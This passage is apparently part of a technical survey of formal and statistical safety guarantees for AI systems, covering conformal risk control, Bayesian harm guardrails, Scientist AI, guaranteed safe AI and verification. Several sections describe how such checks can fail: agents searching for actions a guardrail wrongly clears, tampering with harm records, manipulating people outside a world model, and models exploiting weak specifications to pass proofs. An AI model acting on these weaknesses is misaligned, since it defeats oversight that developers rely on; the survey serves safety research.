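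### An average over calibration draws in practice

The result of a single calibration can differ from the average. In a test in *Conformal Risk Control*, a model marked growths in medical images, with 1,000 images used for calibration and a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, and one in twenty exceeded 11.7%. Some of this variation came from the choice of the 781 images used to measure each result.

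A high-confidence bound prevents most of these excesses but requires a lower measured loss. With 1,000 calibration cases, a 10% limit and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality allows at most 6.6%, whereas conformal risk control allows 9.9%. Angelopoulos found Learn-then-Test, a high-confidence method, more conservative than conformal methods on both image labelling and medical images.

A company that calibrates once and then serves millions of people relies on a single calibration sample, so a high-confidence bound suits it better. If it recalibrates every week on fresh data, its long-run harm rate should approach the average across calibration samples, provided the source of cases stays the same. The choice of bound matters less as data accumulate, because Hoeffding's margin shrinks to 0.3 percentage points with 100,000 calibration cases.

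### What the reference policy has to supply

Conformal policy control needs a reference policy whose own risk is within the tolerance. A language model before safety training often fails this condition. A model that refuses everything may meet it, but it gives every useful answer a probability of zero, and no value of β can raise that probability. The reference policy therefore also has to give varied answers.

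The estimate also depends on correctly labelled losses, and the cap can magnify labelling mistakes. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers in the three-action example are harmful dose recommendations that the labellers marked as harmless. At β = 2, the capped policy gives such answers four times as often, which adds 4 points of harm that the estimate does not include.

The environment must stay the same too. If the calibration cases come from one source and the next case from another, the average loss can rise by up to B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. An operator who knows how much more common each kind of prompt has become can reweight the calibration cases, but this does not help with kinds that never occurred before. Conformal decision theory instead adjusts the setting after each observed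 loss, so it responds to harm that has already happened. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), it controls long-run risk without assumptions about the source of the cases.

Useful new behaviour is the hardest case. Suppose the reference policy gives a kind of answer once in a million prompts, and the developer wants the new policy to give it to 10% of prompts. Each such answer then has a weight of 100,000, the ratio of the two rates. With 1,000 records, the allowance for the next case alone raises the estimated risk to 99%, even if the answer is safe.

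Long outputs cause a similar problem even without any new kind of behaviour. If the new policy makes each of the 500 words in an answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely. Allowing an increase that large gives an estimated risk of 13% with 1,000 records and no recorded harm, and reducing that estimate to 1% takes about 14,300 records. The ratios also compound over an agent's steps, as they do for a quantilizer, so the records may justify only a tiny change in each step of a long task.

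## Bounding the probability of harm of each action at run time

Conformal policy control limits how often a new policy takes each kind of action, so the policy can do little that is absent from the old records. A guardrail could instead check each proposed action just before the system takes it. This requires the probability that the action will cause harm, which depends on how the world works. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose weighting many theories of the world by the evidence and blocking an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

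The theories are like a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails when the right expert is in the minority. Following the most alarming forecast never understates the danger, but it lets even the least credible expert block any action. The proposal therefore uses the evidence to decide which alarming forecasts to take seriously.

### Weighing theories by the evidence

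A theory here is a complete probabilistic account of what the system observes. It also assigns a probability of harm to every action in every context, where harm is a yes-or-no event H. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ), which Bayes' rule updates on the data D to give a posterior weight P(τ|D).

Suppose an assistant is about to recommend a dose of one drug to someone who already takes another, and the guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm is above 5%.

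| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs do not interact | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| They interact mildly | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| They interact severely | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 |

The products add up to an average harm probability of 0.87%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the recommendation. If the drugs interact severely, the true probability is 60%.

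### The bound for independent data

The simpler of the two results replaces the average with a single cautious theory τ̃, the one with the largest product in the last column. Here that is the severe interaction, so the guardrail uses 60% and blocks the recommendation. If the observations are independent draws from one source and the true theory τ* has a prior weight above zero, then after some number N of observations

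P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D)

for every context and action x. The proof relies on the fact that, with enough data, the true theory gets the largest posterior weight. Writing h(τ) for the harm probability under τ,

P(τ*|D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃|D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*|D) × h(τ*).

The first inequality holds because τ* has the largest weight, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*|D) gives the result.

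The theorem gives no value for N, so this guarantee is asymptotic. Suppose the true accident rate is one in 1,000 trials, and a rival theory with 100 times the prior weight of the true theory puts it at one in 10,000. The true theory typically matches the rival's weight after about 3,300 trials, but calculating this number requires knowing the true rate.

### The bound for an agent's own data

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. The true theory may then never have the highest posterior weight, but it is unlikely to lose most of its weight. If the data come from the true theory, the inverse of its posterior weight never rises on average. Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight,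 P(τ*).

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The theories it keeps form the cautious set. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t and for every context and action x,

P(H | x, τ*, D_t) ≤ the largest P(H | x, τ, D_t) among theories τ in the cautious set.

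The combined weight can't exceed 1, so every theory with a weight of at least α is in the set, and the true theory's weight stays above α except with probability δ. In the drug example, α = 0.05 excludes the severe interaction, so the bound is 2% and the guardrail allows the recommendation. With α = 0.005, the bound is 60%.

The failure probability δ covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the risk from each action still adds up. If the guardrail blocks every action whose bound exceeds C, the total probability of harm over T actions is at most δ + T × C. For 25 actions with C = 0.2% and δ = 5%, this bound is 10%. For a million actions with the same δ, keeping the bound at 10% requires a C of 5 in 100 million.

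### How small α has to be

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' test has 1,024 equally likely theories, so the true one has a prior weight of 1/1,024. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A weaker version of the theorem does not need the cautious set. It divides the largest product of weight and harm probability by δ × P(τ*). Here, that multiplies the product by 20,480, so a theory with a weight of 1% and a harm probability of 0.5% is enough to push the bound above 1, which makes it vacuous.

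A realistic theory of the world would have a far smaller prior weight. If it takes 1,000 bits to write down and each bit halves the weight, α must be below 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. Suppose a false theory starts with the same weight as the true one, and each observation typically multiplies the odds against it by 1.1. It leaves the cautious set after about 100 observations in the small test, but only after about 7,300 with the 1,000-bit theory. That delay may be tolerable, but a false theory that agrees with the true one about everything observed so far keeps its weight relative to the true one, and a tiny α admits vast numbers of such theories. The developer also has to choose α without knowing the prior weight of the true theory, unless all the weights are equal.

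### The exploding bandit

The test uses a 10-armed bandit, which is a simulated slot machine. Each arm has some of 10 possible features, and a hidden list determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory.

An episode ends after 25 pulls, when the guardrail blocks all the arms, or when a reward exceeds a threshold and the machine explodes. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, with several values of the limit C.

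| How the guardrail estimates harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst theory in the cautious set, small α | Blocked almost every arm, with few explosions and little reward |
| Worst theory in the cautious set, α near 1 | Blocked few arms, with frequent explosions |
| Theory with the largest product | About as cautious as a small α |
| Average over all theories | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits |
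| The true theory | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at C = 10% |

A limit of 10% was unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion. With intermediate values of α, the cautious set performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore does not show that the more complicated method balances safety and reward better.

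A further test compared the bounds with the true harm probabilities when the agent pulled arms at random and nothing blocked it. The theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. With larger values of α, the bound still held much more often than guaranteed overall, because it overestimated the harm probability of less dangerous arms. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A developer who looked only at how often the bound held overall would miss these underestimates, which are the errors that matter most.

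### When harm goes unrecorded

The developer needs data that carry information about harm, but does not have to write down a definition of it. Suppose a hospital's system learns about injuries from incident reports. Under one theory, H means that a patient was injured, while under a rival theory it means that somebody filed a report. As long as every injury produces a report, the two theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights does not change.

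If an injury goes unreported, the evidence favours the wrong theory. A theory that gave a missing report a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1,000 times less probable relative to one that predicted no report. After a few such cases, the correct theory could drop out of the cautious set, and the guardrail would then allow actions that cause unreported injuries.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer. If α is small enough, both theories very probably remain in the set until the recording first fails. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper, however late it comes. This does not help if the recording fails without any action by the agent, such as when a nurse forgets to file a report.

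### When the true theory is missing

Both theorems require the true theory to be in the set. Suppose an action harms people in half of all cases, but the set contains only two theories, initially equally likely, with harm rates of 40% and 60%. Each harmless case multiplies the odds in favour of the 40% theory by 1.5, and each harmful case divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 cases, it would be unremarkable to have seen 100 more harmless cases than harmful ones, but the odds in favour of the 40% theory would then be 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The cautious set would contain only that theory, and the bound would be below the true rate. More data would not solve the problem, because the odds keep shifting back and forth between the two theories.

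When one theory is closest to the truth and the data are independent, the weights converge on that theory. The bound then applies to the probability of harm under that theory, which may differ from the true probability. Adding more theories makes the set more likely to contain the truth, but also lowers the prior weight of each and makes the posterior harder to compute.

### Computing the bound, and agents that search for loopholes

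With 10 features, there are 1,024 theories, and a computer can update all their weights exactly. With 100 features, there would be about 10³⁰ theories, and the guardrail would have to work from a sample. Sampling finds the likely theories easily but can miss an alarming one at the edge of the cautious set. With α at 0.00005, such a theory appears about once in 20,000 draws, so it would take about 60,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to propose theories that are plausible and alarming. They also hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, like people's stories about what could go wrong, but they leave the bounds for these to future work.

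Another problem with a trained estimator is that an agent searching for actions that pass the check may find dangerous ones that the estimator wrongly clears. The exact bound still holds under such a search because it covers every possible action. If an estimator wrongly clears one dangerous action in 10,000, and the agent tries 10,000 dangerous actions on which the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem, since the agent could learn to find such loopholes.

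### Excessive caution and the use of a mentor

Even an exact guardrail can block harmless actions indefinitely. A theory in which some untried action is disastrous may fit all the evidence, because nobody has taken the action. If that theory starts with a thousandth of the true theory's weight, it keeps that ratio, so an α of 0.00005 still leaves it in the set once the true theory dominates. A mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, could provide the missing evidence by taking the action without harm.

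Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already built an idealised agent around such a mentor. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes the most plausible models of the world until their combined posterior weight exceeds a share β.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case return across those models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates what the mentor would earn there.
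4. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case return is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent does.

The safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, provided that a program of limited complexity could recognise it. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever takes an action that causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. Until E happens, no observation can make this model less probable relative to the true one, so it stays in the agent's set if β is high enough. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case return of zero.

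The same untested, alarming theories that make a guardrail overcautious therefore make this agent safe. Developers do not have to foresee or describe a catastrophe for the agent to avoid it, but the agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good, such as the first cure for a disease. If w is one in a million, keeping the probability below 5% requires a β of at least 99.999995%.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no figures for any finite time. Once the mentor has caused an event, the agent can cause it too, so the mentor has to be trustworthy. Running the agent is practical only with very simple sets of models.

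*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar caution to an agent that copies a demonstrator. The agent deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator to act. The theorem about the cautious set is a variant of a result from this paper. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses such an imitator as the reference policy for a KL penalty. This strengthens the protection, but the trained policy may sometimes have to refuse to act.

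Research in 2025 moved towards guarantees over a limited time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) measures an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A 99.99% chance at each step gives only about a 90% chance over 1,000 steps, so the agent's total shortfall from its mentor must shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain in unfamiliar situations. Its bound on total policy loss grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which limits it to small problems. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn which actions help.

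### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes as a system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals. The immediate aim is to build a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

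*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed account, in the form of a safety case. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate established facts from records of what people have claimed, so that the Predictor learns to explain human statements instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers.

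To decide whether to release an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases it and if the system withholds it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

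The rule compares log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds by 3.7. A fixed threshold on this scale can block tiny absolute increases in rare harms while allowing much larger increases in common ones. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised a risk from one in a billion to one in a million, an increase of 6.9 in log-odds, but release one that raised a risk from 20% to 30%, an increase of 0.54.

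The Predictor approximates the average over theories, as the plain-average guardrail did in the bandit test, and the rule includes no search for the most alarming plausible theory. The 2026 guarantee is therefore relative to the exact posterior. If the data do not reveal a hazard, the average may understate it without violating the guarantee.

### What the 2026 theorem bounds

The new theorem concerns the training process instead of a single action. It calls a Predictor dangerous if running it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen catastrophe by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. At every stage of training,

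P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If all randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into bands with similar training loss, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share. The inequality follows in a few lines from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this calculation as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. However, a single flaw could cause every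 error, and if one Predictor in a million in some band had that flaw, R_shell would be at least one in a million. The bound would then be vacuous if C_bad were a million or more.

They argue that C_bad is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences, so training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. Nobody can currently calculate C_bad or R_shell. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. The safety case also assumes that the risks from many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk.

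So far the published work is mainly theoretical. The safety case specifies what the data processing must achieve but does not include a finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical tests to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

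Critics also question whether a separate guardrail would work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses its theorems on filtering to argue that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. A LessWrong comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that the paper draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents, since a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody uses its ratings to choose moves. The 2026 safety case assigns choices about how to use predictions to separate code that people can audit, and its guarantee does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor.

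## Proofs of safety relative to a model of the world

A Bayesian guardrail weighs many theories of the world and returns a probability of harm. Engineers can instead write down a mathematical model of the world, state exactly what must not happen in it, and prove that the system never lets it happen. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has three parts:

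- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier issues a certificate, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked, so a high rank is little evidence that an option is feasible.

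| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
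| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound on the failure probability, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8, at which it can quantify after a finite time how much it has left unchecked. Bayesian harm bounds could serve as a verifier, since the paper's framework allows a probability distribution over world models.

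Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges in support of modelling. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Unlike a bridge, however, an AI system might react to its inspectors or look for gaps in their calculations.

### A shield for a robot in a corridor

Suppose a neural network drives the tea robot down the hall towards a closed door. A shield is a separate program that checks each action the network proposes and replaces any that are unsafe.

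In the world model, the robot is d metres from the door and moves at v metres per second. The network picks an acceleration every half second, and the brakes can always slow the robot by at least b = 1 metre per second each second. The specification is that the robot never reaches the door while it is still moving. Stopping takes at most v²/(2b) metres, so the spare distance is

h = d − v²/(2b).

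The shield allows an acceleration if h will still be zero or more half a second later. Otherwise it brakes. The certificate consists of the formula for h and three facts:

1. At the start, h is zero or more.
2. Braking never lowers h, because the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap.
3. Under a constant acceleration, h only rises or only falls within each half second, so if it is zero or more at both ends, it is zero or more throughout.

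It follows that h never drops below zero, and the robot can always stop in time. For example, if the robot is 3.2 metres from the door and moving at 2 metres per second, h is 1.2. The network proposes keeping the same speed, which would leave a gap of 2.2 metres and an h of 0.2, so the shield allows it. The network then proposes the same speed again, but this would reduce h to −0.8, so the shield brakes and the robot stops 0.2 metres from the door.

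The proof covers every state in the model with certainty, and it works for a network of any size because it doesn't depend on the network. But it guarantees safety in the real world only if the model includes everything that can really happen. If the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot by only 0.8 metres per second each second, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop and hits the door, even though the proof contains no mistake. An engineer who puts 0.8 into the model gets a shield that brakes half a second earlier and is safe on both floors. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it includes everything that can really happen, and perhaps some things that cannot. As a result, the robot is sometimes slower than it needs to be.

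### Certificates for systems with chance

A certificate can also bound a probability. Suppose the tea in the cup sloshes at a level from 0 to 10. At 0 it comes to rest for good, and at 10 it spills. From any level in between, it rises by one level with probability 1/4 and falls by one with probability 3/4 each second. Let V(k) = (1/3)^(10 − k), which equals 1 when the tea spills. The average value of V a second later is

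1/4 × 3V(k) + 3/4 × V(k)/3 = V(k).

V therefore never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. Starting from level 3, the probability that a spill ever happens is at most (1/3)⁷, or 1 in 2,187. The exact probability is 1 in 2,271. Finding a function like V can be hard, but checking this one takes nine short calculations, one for each level from 1 to 9.

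### Verifying the network itself

A shield needs a safe action to fall back on. Where none exists, a developer may have to prove something about the network itself. Suppose a small network sets the robot's speed from the gap x, in metres, by the formula

speed = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

and the developer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1 for gaps between 0 and 2. The quickest method calculates a range for each neuron separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the speed lies between −1 and 2, which is true but too loose to prove the property. The verifier can then split the problem at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below 1 the speed is x, and above 1 it is x − (x − 1) = 1, so the property holds.

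Each neuron of this type can double the number of cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of a drone collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 such neurons each. Each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, although a good verifier rules out most of them in bulk. One property was that if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

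The difficulty of verifying a neural network depends as much on the property to be proved as on the network's size. The 2022 edition of an annual competition for verifiers included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the task was to show that slight changes to one picture do not change the label the classifier gives it. Changes this small cannot switch most neurons on or off, so the verifier has few cases to check separately. Such a proof covers only slight variations of one picture, and it does not show that the label is correct.

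In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for these tools to verify usefully. Hatfield-Dodds also points out that many proofs treat a computer's numbers as real numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so a network that then subtracts 16,777,216 outputs 0 rather than the 1 that a proof about real numbers would guarantee. A verifier can follow the machine's rounding rules instead, but the proof is then harder and applies only to hardware that rounds the same way and adds the numbers in the same order.

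### Whether anyone can model the world closely enough

Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because the developer still has to persuade people that the model matches reality. The developer might do better to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong.

Training a model on data does not remove this difficulty. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that current learned models predict well but usually leave out the assumptions, causes and operating limits that a safety claim needs. Suppose operators slow their robots down whenever the hall is dark. The records may then show few collisions in the dark, and a model trained on them could predict that a fast robot is safe there too.

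Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The robot in the hall makes 172,800 decisions a day. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe day is only 84%, and raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about 6 in a billion. By the zero-failure rule, supporting an ε that small takes about 520 million steps without a model error. A hundred robots could collect them in a month, provided that errors are independent and the building does not change.

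For people, they suggest a model that allows any behaviour within stated limits. If a person in the hall may walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot must keep a gap of v²/(2b) + 1.5v/b, which is 5 metres at full speed. Near a doorway where someone could step out half a metre ahead, it has to slow to 0.3 metres per second. The guarantee requires no theory of why people walk where they do, but the robot would be very slow in a building with many doors.

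This works because walking speed has a limit that everybody accepts. The equivalent for an assistant that talks to people is much less clear. If the model includes every possible reaction a reader could have to a sentence, no answer passes the check. If it includes only the likely reactions, it is no longer a sound over-approximation, and a manipulative system could look for the reactions it omits. This is the critics' strongest argument, because many of the worst risks from capable AI involve influence over people.

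Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible too. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. A system could learn by trial and error that a certain message deceives one person in a hundred, even if nobody had a model that established limits on how people would respond to all messages.

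They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. All the guarantees considered so far rely on such assumptions. Explicit assumptions are easier to audit and monitor. The corridor robot, for instance, could measure its braking and slow down when the measurement falls below the value in the model. This helps only if the robot detects the change early enough to stop.

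### Specifying harm, and matching a proof to a machine

The specification for the corridor takes one line, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against "harmful" advice from a chatbot is far harder to write. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the system itself believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. Learning the specification from human feedback brings back the problems of reward learning, including the problem that many reward functions fit the same data.

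A specification for a whole system can be simpler than one for its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anything" can be stated in terms of positions and speeds, whereas nobody can define mathematically what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. A proof that the car meets this specification has to allow for camera errors.

For DNA synthesis, the difficulty of a safety proof and the protection it gives depend heavily on the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that verifies that a genetic sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Objecting to a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also includes a much narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot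 make certain listed pathogens. Proving this requires no biology beyond the list, but the proof does not protect against dangerous sequences that the list omits.

Defenders have proposed an intermediate check that rejects any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. It would compare each viral protein with the proteins on the cell's surface, without simulating a whole body. But it would block some useful gene therapies and still need accurate predictions of how those proteins interact.

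Even with a good specification, a proof applies to a design, and people still have to establish that the actual machine matches it. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain faults in the program but could not rule out a defective transistor. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A customer who uses an AI model over the internet can be even less sure that a proof applies to the system they are using, because a valid certificate does not show which model is answering.

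The two sides partly agree. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one of several safety methods and broadly favours using AI to write verified software. Defenders accept that the approach suits well-understood domains, such as power grids and supply chains, and do not expect it to certify a chatbot in open conversation. The two sides disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI lies within those domains. Defenders argue that many narrow applications would together reduce the danger meaningfully, particularly if they secured infrastructure that a hostile AI system might attack.

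### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, runs a £59 million programme based on this approach. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI controlling safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

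ARIA has since dropped large parts of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a phase that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved £18 million from that work into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

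ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then cancelled the second phase of projects on physical systems such as supply chains and turned to cybersecurity. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which weakened the case for demonstrating a safer way to deploy it. In the revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and published in May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

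The programme runs until the end of 2027. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. The results so far are mostly groundwork. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and is developing applications with companies. Several of the theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* have finished, while others continue, including one on certificates similar to the function V for the sloshing tea.

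One of Ammann's aims is to have AI find such certificates. A neural network would search for the function, and a small trusted program would check it, so nobody would have to trust the network. The new focus on software has a precedent. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

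The shift brings the programme closer to what its critics recommended, but it is weak evidence that they were right about modelling. ARIA attributes the shift to the speed of AI progress, and it ended the physical applications before it could find out whether the guarantees would hold in practice.

### When AI writes the proofs

Formal verification used to take experts years, which limited it to a few critical programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the company Theorem. An automatic procedure first turned existing fuzzing tests, which run software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. Testing could not cover all of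 these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site. The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. A person reading one line per second would need almost six years to read all 180 million lines, but nobody has to, because a proof checker called Rocq checks every step. During the work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

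These proofs are about compiled code, so they leave less room for a mismatch with the running program than proofs about an idealised version would. They apply to one type of processor, RISC-V, and mainly to errors in the use of memory, so a program could pass and still give wrong answers. Claude also proved a richer property in one case, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm follows its published standard, which was possible because the standard already existed.

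When proofs are easy to produce, people still have the harder task of deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification services, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software toolkit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In their view, such a run is very good at finding bugs but does not establish that the code is correct.

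If a sorting program's specification says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is easy. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A model that writes both the program and the specification could make this mistake by accident, or learn to exploit it if training rewards finished proofs. The proof checker would accept the result either way. Ammann's plan therefore includes tools that help people audit specifications, for example by showing them surprising cases that a draft allows.

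The most immediate benefit for AI safety is probably in the ordinary software around a model: the sandbox that contains it, the shield that checks its actions and the firewall that protects its weights. Each has a fairly clear specification, but it remains as hard as before to specify what counts as a good answer from the model.

### Proofs that use a network's internal workings

Proofs about a network's behaviour might become shorter if people understood how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of a few numbers, and compared 102 ways of proving a lower limit on the transformers' accuracy.

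The most direct way to prove a guarantee is to run the network on every input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million runs. The count grows exponentially with the length of the input, so this method is infeasible for a language model. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. The prover can then check these two steps separately on far fewer combinations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of it gave tighter performance bounds.

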